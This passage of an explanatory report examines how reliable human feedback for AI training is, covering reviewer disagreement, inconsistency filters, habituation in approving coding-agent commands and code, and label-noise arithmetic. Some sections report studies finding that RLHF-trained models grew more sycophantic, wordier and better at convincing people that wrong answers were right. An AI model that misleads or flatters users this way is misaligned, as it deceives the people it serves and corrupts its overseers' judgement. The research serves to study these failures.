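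The same paper reports the more alarming figure that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar pairs they rated. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 55% of which had scores at least 15 points apart. PRISM's 8,011 opening requests received up to four answers each, which makes up to six pairs per request and about 48,000 in total. That is close to the size of the larger pool, so the pool probably consists mostly of different answers to the same request, which participants were supposed to score differently.

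### Similar requests with different scores

The other dataset was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. No request appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar ones. Even after lowering their similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, they found only seven pairs. The same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons, or 36%.

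That figure is weak evidence about consistency, because many of the requests differ in ways that matter. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and their final set could include two versions of the same starting request. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harm. In one pair, for example, one request was about how a school records grades, and the other was about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The average ratings were 28 and 51, which suggests people were reading carefully.

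The three pairs that one of the researchers judged equivalent are better evidence:

| Subject of both requests | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Even these pairs aren't perfectly matched. One app request specifies finding weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other asks for "detailed steps". Under Ghafouri and colleagues' rules, a stated safety purpose makes a request less harmful. One reactor request asks for a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for maximum power output. People rated the second 15 points lower on average, so many of them may have seen the same difference in meaning.

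Without exact repeats, we also can't tell how much of the 22% or 24% comes from the wording and how much from ordinary variation in a person's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey, in which two of 15 participants (about 13%) rated equivalent material at least 15 points apart. Wording probably affects harm ratings, as it affects answers in other surveys, but these results don't show by how much.

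### What a filter removes

If some reviewers are inconsistent, the obvious response is to remove them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested what this does to the harm labels in PluriHarms, and report that it flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. What this means depends on how they measured inconsistency. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or child harm, they calculated:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings

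Dividing the variance of a reviewer's ratings within a theme by the variance of ratings picked at random from the same reviewer measures how widely their ratings spread within the theme, not whether they would give the same rating again. Suppose five requests about privacy range from a question about public records to a plan for stalking someone. One reviewer rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. If five of this reviewer's ratings picked at random also have a variance of 800, the ratio is 1. Another reviewer rates the same requests 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, a variance of 10, and their random ratings have a variance of 100, so the ratio is 0.1. The second reviewer counts as far more consistent, even though the first was better at telling mild requests from dangerous ones.

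Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small review teams by repeatedly drawing five people from all the reviewers, five from the more consistent half and five from the less consistent half. They labelled a prompt harmful if most of the team rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the label flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts with the more consistent half and on 11 with the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent reviewers therefore seems to have flipped about 11% of the labels, and the published 18.6% appears to add both sets of flips together. Removing a random half of the reviewers would also flip some prompts whose ratings are close to 50, so even the 11% needs to be compared with the result of a random removal.

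The filter also favours reviewers who see requests as more harmful. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that unstable judgements tend to be lenient. Another explanation is that people who rate nearly everything in a theme as very harmful have little room to vary, so they score as more consistent.

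A filter like this can turn a majority into a minority. Suppose 55 of 100 reviewers call a request harmless and 45 call it harmful. The developer removes the 50 reviewers with the highest inconsistency. Most of them are lenient, and 35 had said "harmless". Of the 50 who remain, 20 say "harmless" and 30 say "harmful". The majority label has changed to "harmful", although nobody has shown that any of the 35 would have answered differently a week later.

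There is less evidence that the filter would remove particular social groups. The personal traits that Li and colleagues measured explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted inconsistency. Men, liberals and people with more education did give lower harm ratings in Li and colleagues' study, so a filter that removes lenient reviewers might remove more of them. The filter mainly removes people who see less harm, whatever their social group. Some of their low ratings probably reflect real opinions, since Li and colleagues could predict harm ratings better with models adapted to each person.

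Developers can avoid much of this problem by filtering on exact repeats and comparing the average ratings of the people they keep with those of the people they remove. If the averages differ greatly, the filter is changing the standard as well as reducing noise. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering on their measure produces a better reward model.

### Three psychiatrists

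Reviewers with similar training can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health, 90 from each of four models. The psychiatrists rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including potential harm, correctness and empathy, without knowing which model had written it. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings.

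Reliability for a single psychiatrist, measured by the ICC, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The lowest figure was for "boundaries", which covers how clearly an answer explains the AI's limits and advises professional help. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, well below chance. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall ICC from 0.269 to 0.525, which is only fair.

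Suicide and self-harm were among the subjects reviewers disagreed about most in Jafari and colleagues' data, and they are also the ones where a bad answer can do most damage. Ratings were on average 0.598 points from the mean for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest figure. The difference between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Jafari and colleagues say that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, but the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

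Each psychiatrist then gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes about how they had approached the ratings:

| | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Could this answer hurt someone? | Will this person go on to seek help? | Does it suit the person's culture and admit what an AI can't know? |
| Average rating | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| Correlation between empathy and boundaries ratings | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

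The boundaries scale gives the strongest evidence that outlook affected the ratings. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. Neither slips nor a lack of opinion could produce such a regular pattern. C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

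The evidence is weaker for the other scales. Jafari and colleagues argue that C had a coherent outlook because C gave the lowest quality ratings and judged the answers most harmful. But C's average harm ratings were 4.73 and 4.78, and on the published scales a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C used the scales as written, C judged the answers least harmful. Ratings this close to the maximum also lower the ICC, because they barely vary between answers.

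Three reviewers are too few to separate an outlook from the person who holds it. Another psychiatrist who put safety first might have rated very differently from A. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how consistent they were, and some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. The researchers interviewed them after the rating was finished, to look for explanations of the disagreements already measured. People can give a sincere and sensible account of their approach that doesn't match what they did. All three psychiatrists had trained in the United States, so a more international group might disagree in other ways.

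### Whether a better rubric would help

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have produced agreement. They argue that one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical position, and that long discussions may produce conformity instead of better judgement. This is convincing for some of the disagreement, but their own rubric probably caused part of it. The boundaries scale combined two separate questions:

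- A score of 2 meant no disclaimer, and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans.
- A score of 4 meant a clear statement of the AI's role, and a recommendation to seek professional care when warranted.

Many answers could recommend a doctor without a disclaimer, and the scale has no obvious score for them. C's 2 fits the scale's wording on disclaimers, and A's 4 fits its wording on professional care. Reviewers would probably have agreed much more if they had been asked two yes-or-no questions, "Does the answer say that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it recommend professional help where needed?" The psychiatrists might still disagree about whether an AI should always include a disclaimer, but the developer could settle that by policy. The data would at least record accurately what each answer contained.

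Psychiatrists agree more on some other tasks. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), the profession's handbook of diagnostic criteria, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Poor agreement between clinicians was part of the reason for writing the manual. The range shows that psychiatrists can agree well when they have explicit criteria and a patient to examine, but that criteria don't guarantee agreement.

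Rubrics seem most useful when reviewers are deciding whether something is present. Clearer definitions helped Nakamura and colleagues with a question about what a text discussed. Rubrics are less useful when reviewers have to predict how an answer will affect someone they can't see. Psychiatrist B said that the same response might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that each reviewer might imagine a different person. Giving reviewers the user's age, history and access to care with each item might therefore help more than longer definitions.

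### Errors that reviewers share

All these methods start from disagreement, so they miss errors that every reviewer makes. For example, all four reviewers preferred the warm email with the wrong time.

Training can make such errors more common because it rewards whatever reviewers approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that training on human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). After RLHF, over 80% of answers received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%, while all four kinds became more common on one of the paper's main tests.

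*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on PRISM's ratings with the people who had supplied those ratings. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned to talk with four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another adapted to each participant through its prompt. The researchers had trained the other two on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's preferences together and one with an adjustment for each person.

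Participants preferred the two trained models, but those models had also become more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and did more to build a relationship with the user. They had also become wordier, even though the original study had instructed its models to keep answers under 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings.

Adjusting the model for each person added little to training on everyone's preferences together. This suggests that much of what the model learned was common to most participants, although a better personalisation method might reveal larger differences.

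Whether such a taste counts as an error depends on what the developer is trying to measure. Ratings from people who enjoy a warm, chatty model are accurate if the aim is a pleasant conversation, but misleading if the aim is good advice. Kirk, Liu and colleagues warn that the traits people reward in a short test may harm them over a longer period, but their experiment measured only short-term preference.

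A developer can test whether reviewers share a preference by showing them pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. One answer might pad out the other without adding information, or might endorse a user's false claim that the other corrects. If reviewers favour the padded or agreeable answer, their other judgements may lean the same way.

### What to do with disputed items

When reviewers interpret an instruction differently, the developer should rewrite it and test the new version on people who haven't seen the items. Splitting a broad question into narrower ones often helps, but the developer then has to decide how much each one counts. Otherwise reviewers will weight the answers by their own priorities, and their overall scores will still differ.

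Expertise helps when the dispute is about a fact that some reviewers can't check. Most people can't tell whether a request about boron levels in a reactor is dangerous, so a nuclear engineer's answer is more useful than ten more guesses. Expertise is less likely to settle a dispute about priorities, as the three psychiatrists showed.

If informed reviewers understand the question and still disagree, the developer should keep their separate answers. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 on the boundaries scale gives a 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer with slightly over-directive advice, but neither psychiatrist had described the answer that way. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before rating, and storing it with each rating. The developer of a crisis line could then give more weight to reviewers who put safety first, and any developer could send the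 most disputed kinds of conversation to a person. The developer of a general chatbot has no obvious outlook to favor, because they can't know who will use it next.

Dropping an item makes sense when reviewers had nothing to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving greetings and other small talk out of preference data, or asking only whether the reply is acceptable. It is riskier to drop items automatically whenever the scores are far apart, as HelpSteer2-Preference did. In a mental health project, that rule would tend to remove answers about suicide and keep answers about ADHD, so the model would get the least guidance on the topics where mistakes are most dangerous.

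## How workload changes what reviewers catch

Reviewers can also change their standard unintentionally as they review more. Most of the evidence comes from software. Coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, can prompt a person for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, and each answer leaves a dated record. Some studies look at people approving an agent's actions one by one as it works, and others at people reviewing finished code before it goes into use.

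### One dangerous command per session

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people read these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

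Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of flawed outputs early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The check and the tester both blocked 137 commands, the check alone blocked 800, the tester alone 6, and 110 got past both.

Anthropic published these figures in an announcement that the automated check would replace most permission requests, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Testers also had no code of their own to lose, and some may have noticed the danger but clicked "approve" anyway because it was only a study. The experiment counts those approvals as misses. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

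The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and the announcement doesn't say whether the timing was random or how many testers saw the command late. If people who click quickly were more likely to get through 50 requests before the command appeared, the late group would contain more of them, and part of the fall would reflect that difference rather than how long the testers had been working.

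In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans, in which the agent describes how it intends to do a task. Anthropic interprets the difference to mean that people examine plans but approve commands without examining them. That may be true, but a plan also gives the user more to disagree with, while most commands are routine steps. Someone who read every command carefully might approve 97% of them too. The planted command is useful because we can't tell from the approval rate alone whether people are reading.

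Smaller-scale research from outside Anthropic suggests the same. In a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading permission requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. Missing or inadequate human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information to judge it (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, so reading the request more carefully wouldn't help.

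People may also have good reasons to stop approving each step. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rises with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking every action to watching for problems, which may be a better use of their attention.

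### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied people who review finished code. When a programmer or an agent wants to change a shared project, they submit a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes for someone else to check. The reviewer can approve it, request changes or just leave comments. The researchers took 11,429 reviews of AI-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by 400 people who had each done at least ten. They put each person's reviews in order and compared early ones with late ones:

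| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The rise of 14.5 percentage points is the difference between the two ends of the trend. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the approval rate rose less than half as much, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% stayed the same.

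The researchers think the most likely cause is habituation, a fall in scrutiny after many similar reviews. Another possible explanation is that the code improved and reviewers had reason to trust the agents more. The agents received updates during 2025, and nobody measured the quality of their code.

Yu and colleagues give several reasons for preferring habituation, but most of them are also consistent with the AI code getting better. They found that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of AI-written code rose. This rules out a general loosening of standards, but approvals would also diverge this way if the agents improved and the human programmers didn't. Typical pull requests didn't get smaller, so the reviewers' task probably wasn't getting easier in that respect, but code can improve without getting shorter.

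The researchers also fitted a separate model for each reviewer and found that the number of past reviews predicted approval better than the date did. The two effects are hard to separate for a single reviewer because both numbers only increase, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. Experience could also lead to justified trust as easily as to carelessness.

The researchers argue that reviewers hadn't simply learned to trust the agents, mainly because comments per review fell by 22%. If trust were the explanation, they say, approvals would have risen while people inspected the code as closely as before. But the fall in comments adds little to what the approvals already show, because a reviewer who approves code usually has less to say about it. Reviews that ended in something other than approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6% of the total, a drop of 20%. If those reviews kept the same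 average number of comments and approvals had none, comments per review would fall from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This doesn't settle the question either, because it includes time spent waiting in a queue, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

A follow-up on the same data further complicates the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for signs of waning effort in 10,104 comments. They expected later comments to be less varied, less technical and less likely to ask for a specific change, but found no steady decline in any of these. Average length barely changed, from 17.6 words in the first tenth of comments to 17.5 in the last. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but seem to have written them about as carefully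 as before. Approvals did rise, but the cause is still unknown. To find it, researchers would need to know how many of the approved changes later turned out to be faulty, or plant errors in the code and see whether reviewers catch them.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured workload directly, using a medium-sized software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by completed pull requests per engineer.

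The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than tripled. The company coped mainly by reviewing differently:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
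|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of comments rose even though the share of pull requests with a commented review fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. If the shares in the table cover the same period, the number with a commented review rose from 39 to about 65, and the number with a silent approval rose from 50 to about 155. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many at the end as at the start. Most of the additional reviews were therefore silent approvals, which give a developer the least information.

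He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and programmers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These coarse measures miss security holes, outages and hard-to-maintain code, as the researchers acknowledge. The company may also have reviewed its riskiest code as carefully as before and saved time on the rest.

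Reviewers didn't seem to check AI-written code less carefully than other code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This suggests that reviews became thinner because of the overall load rather than because reviewers trusted AI code more. The evidence is a correlation from one company that was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending on the tools.

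### What reviewers report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked reviewers about their experience. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. People who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived compared their work then and now:

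| Since AI-assisted coding began | Agree or more | Disagree or less |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is more difficult | 56% | 22% |
| I more often review less thoroughly than I want to | 47% | 19% |
| I feel more pressure to review quickly | 42% | 13% |
| Code review drains me more | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for it | 53% | 19% |
| I see more code that is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

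One interviewee said of colleagues who submit code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Others admitted that many people approve pull requests as a formality.

The survey can't show how many faults reviewers miss. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who are unhappy with reviewing may have been more likely to reply. Only about 240 to 320 people answered each of these questions about change, except the one about keeping up. The answers still help explain why reviewers are approving more, which approval logs alone can't show. If the only reason were better code, far fewer reviewers should feel that they are doing a worse job than they want to.

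The detection rate can fall because of the code as well as the reviewer. If more of the errors are subtle (see the last row of the table), reviewers who catch the same kinds of error as before will catch a smaller share of the total.

### Older research on attention

Researchers described much of this long before coding agents existed. Norman Mackworth showed that people get worse at monitoring the longer they do it, which is called the vigilance decrement. People also respond less to an alarm after many false ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Yu and colleagues cite both as reasons to expect rubber-stamping in code review. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the machine but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is usually right, which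 researchers call complacency. Studies of computer security found that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. Anthropic's experiment can't separate these causes, because a tester who has seen 50 permission requests may be tired, used to harmless requests and confident in the agent at once.

A smaller experiment does suggest that one correct result from an AI can make people less careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and contained a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the test but broke one of the requirements. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in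 between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Detection does not always fall with more work. In the same experiment, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the halves, they had seen which of their earlier solutions were wrong, so they may have learned to look harder or just become better at this kind of task. Six tasks are also far fewer than the hundreds of requests a busy user might face.

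### Could strain change what reviewers prefer?

Tiredness could affect reviewers' preferences as well as their attention. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that reviewers under sustained strain, such as those who read about abuse or self-harm all day, begin to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance. Nobody has tested this hypothesis.

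When strain shifts many reviewers in the same direction, collecting more judgements doesn't correct the bias. Suppose that 20% of judgements come from reviewers under strain, and that strain makes those reviewers 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more reassuring of two answers. If reviewers would otherwise split evenly, the reassuring answer wins 50% + 0.20 × 15 = 53% of the time. More judgements under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 53% more precise.

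In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 53% win rate corresponds to a score gap of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. In the ideal case, training on these scores multiplies the odds of the reassuring answer over the other one by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3, so a small shift in reviewers' choices could visibly change the model.

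Shared conditions would also make the data less informative than it looks. If 1,000 reviewers each give one judgement, work in groups of 200 and have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their judgements are worth only about as much as those of 48 independent people:

effective number = 1,000 / (1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1) = 1,000 / 20.9 ≈ 48

All these inputs are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from people who moderate harmful content, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a change in people who compare chatbot answers. One of their five predictions is that a reviewer's preference for reassuring answers should grow with exposure to distressing material. Testing this would require records of who reviewed what and when, which companies keep private. Their proposed pilot study would only check whether their measures of reassuring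 language work. Even if it found that models had become more reassuring, the models' developers might have intended that.

### What missed flaws do to the data

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed, and never reject a sound one. The table uses the 17% and 5% detection rates from Anthropic's experiment only as an illustration. Those rates are for dangerous commands, and reviewers of emails or medical notes could do much better or worse.

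| Detection rate | Corrections | Accepted outputs | Flawed outputs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (nobody looks) | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10.0%) |
| 5% | 5 | 995 | 95 (9.5%) |
| 17% | 17 | 983 | 83 (8.4%) |
| 90% | 90 | 910 | 10 (1.1%) |

When detection falls from 17% to 5%, the developer loses 12 of every 17 corrections, or 71%. The share of accepted outputs that are flawed rises only from 8.4% to 9.5%, because accepted outputs were already nearly as bad as unreviewed ones. Tired reviewing therefore mainly reduces the number of corrections, which are the records the model could have learned from.

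A developer could easily fail to notice that reviewers are catching fewer flaws, because the approval rate rises from 98.3% to 99.5%, which looks like a small improvement in the model. The log would look the same if reviewers had kept catching 17% of flaws and the model had made only about 29 flawed outputs in 1,000 instead of 100.

### Which flaws get through

Reviewers find some flaws much more easily than others, so the 17 corrections are not a random sample of the 100 flaws. The developer can't rely on them to show what kinds of mistake the model makes or how common each kind is. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

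One of the defects made a program that adds up a customer's charges ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants did extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of them the checks were generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five other cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

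Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven members. Corrections from a mixed group will therefore mostly reflect the mistakes that its more skilled members can find.

Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are obvious and 50 are subtle, and reviewers catch 30% of the obvious ones and 4% of the subtle ones. They make 15 + 2 = 17 corrections, so they still catch 17% of flaws overall. Subtle flaws are half of all flaws but only 12% of the corrections. Among the accepted outputs, 48 contain a subtle flaw and 35 contain an obvious one. Training on these records would give the model plenty of practice at avoiding obvious mistakes, but also many examples of subtle ones marked as acceptable.

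More reviews of the same kind would keep these proportions the same. Ten times as many outputs would give 150 corrections of obvious flaws, 20 corrections of subtle flaws, and 480 approvals of outputs with subtle flaws.

The problem can also grow from one round of training to the next. If the new model makes half as many obvious mistakes as before and just as many subtle ones, it produces 75 flaws per 1,000 outputs. The same reviewers, working just as carefully, would catch 7.5 obvious flaws and 2 subtle ones on average, so the share of flaws they catch falls from 17% to about 13%. A developer who tested reviewers by planting only obvious errors would not see this decline.

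If workload caused the fall in Anthropic's experiment, flaws that appear late in a session may also be underrepresented. An agent often builds and tests its work before it publishes files or deletes old ones, so the riskiest actions could come after the user has approved dozens of harmless ones.

### How much an approval is worth

How much a developer learns from an approval depends on how differently the reviewer treats flawed and sound outputs. If d is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects, and e is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then:

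odds of a flaw after approval = odds of a flaw before review × (1 − d) / (1 − e)

In the example, 100 outputs are flawed and 900 are sound, so the odds that an output is flawed are 1 to 9 before review. If reviewers detect 17% of flawed outputs and never reject sound ones, an approval multiplies those odds by 0.83. If they detect only 5%, an approval multiplies the odds by 0.95, so the developer learns almost nothing from it.

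Wrong rejections weaken the evidence further. Users reject about 3% of Claude Code's ordinary permission requests. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and that a tired reviewer rejects 5% of the flawed outputs and 3% of the sound ones. The reviewer then makes 5 correct rejections and 27 wrong ones, and 9.8% of the accepted outputs are flawed, compared with 10% before review. Most of the rejections are wrong, so they would also be poor training examples.

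Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each solution from 1 to 5. Of the 43 silent defects that participants failed to fix, 34 (79%) came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of that difference is the time the repair took.

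Reviewers may also approve output for reasons unrelated to its quality. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how they answer agents' permission requests. How closely participants checked requests depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may come from fatigue. They also note that a rejection may apply to a single action or to the agent's whole approach, and the record often doesn't show which.

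A developer who treats every command that ran as approved would include many that no person saw. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command.

Developers can make approvals more informative by recording how long each review took. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving at the same rate, or spend no longer on complex actions than on simple ones. This only works if the log records when the reviewer opened the item. If review time is measured from when the change was submitted, someone who approves a 61-line change four seconds after opening it, without reading it, might appear to have spent all afternoon on it.

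## How much feedback training needs, and how accurate

Wrong labels enter the data when reviewers miss flaws, click carelessly or misread the instructions. Training can tolerate many of them, because each label changes the model only slightly and random mistakes tend to cancel out. The developer still needs more labels than if they were all accurate, and adding labels won't fix mistakes that mostly push the model in the same direction.

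### What random errors cost

Suppose careful reviewers would choose the short email over the warm one 80% of the time, and a share e of the recorded choices come out reversed at random. The developer then sees the short email win this often:

observed share = (1 − e) × 0.80 + e × 0.20

If e is 25%, the observed share is 65%. The short email's lead over an even split has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 15, a factor of 1 − 2e. The sampling error of a percentage halves only when the number of labels quadruples, so the developer needs four times as many labels to see the smaller lead as clearly. In general, the number of labels grows as 1/(1 − 2e)²:

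| Labels flipped | Share of the signal left | Labels needed to match one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Improving very inaccurate reviewers therefore saves the most labels. Cutting the error rate from 40% to 30% reduces the number of labels needed by 75%, while cutting it from 10% to zero reduces the number by 36%.

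Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proved a version of this rule for preference training in *Provably Robust DPO*. Their upper bound on the trained model's error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n), where n is the number of labels and d is the number of values that training adjusts. Keeping that bound constant takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as when e is 0.

The proof needs strong assumptions:

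- Every label has the same chance of being flipped, below 50%, whatever the item.
- The developer knows that chance and trains with a loss that corrects for it.
- Unflipped choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The model's scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and the compared answers cover all of those features.

For a full neural network, the limit doesn't shrink to zero no matter how many labels the developer collects. The rule is good enough for rough planning, but not for predicting how a particular model will turn out.

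Agreement between reviewers gives a rough estimate of e. Suppose every pair has a right answer, equally likely to be on the left or the right, and all reviewers are equally accurate and make independent errors. Then kappa equals (1 − 2e)², and it takes 1/kappa labels to match one perfect label. If these assumptions held for the InstructGPT reviewers, who agreed 73% of the time, kappa would be 0.46, e would be 16%, and 2.2 of their labels would match one perfect label. The estimate fails if reviewers share errors or differ in taste.

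*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless judgement as a coin flip. A reviewer who is careless on 20% of items gets half of those right by chance, so e is 10% and the developer needs 1.6 times as many labels. The paper also cites earlier reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely across public datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software that flagged as suspicious 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic's public dataset and 48% in SHP. The software flags labels that are unlikely according to a model, and the model may be wrong. If 48% of SHP's labels had been flipped at random, it would take about 500 of them to match one perfect label.

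### Flipping labels on purpose

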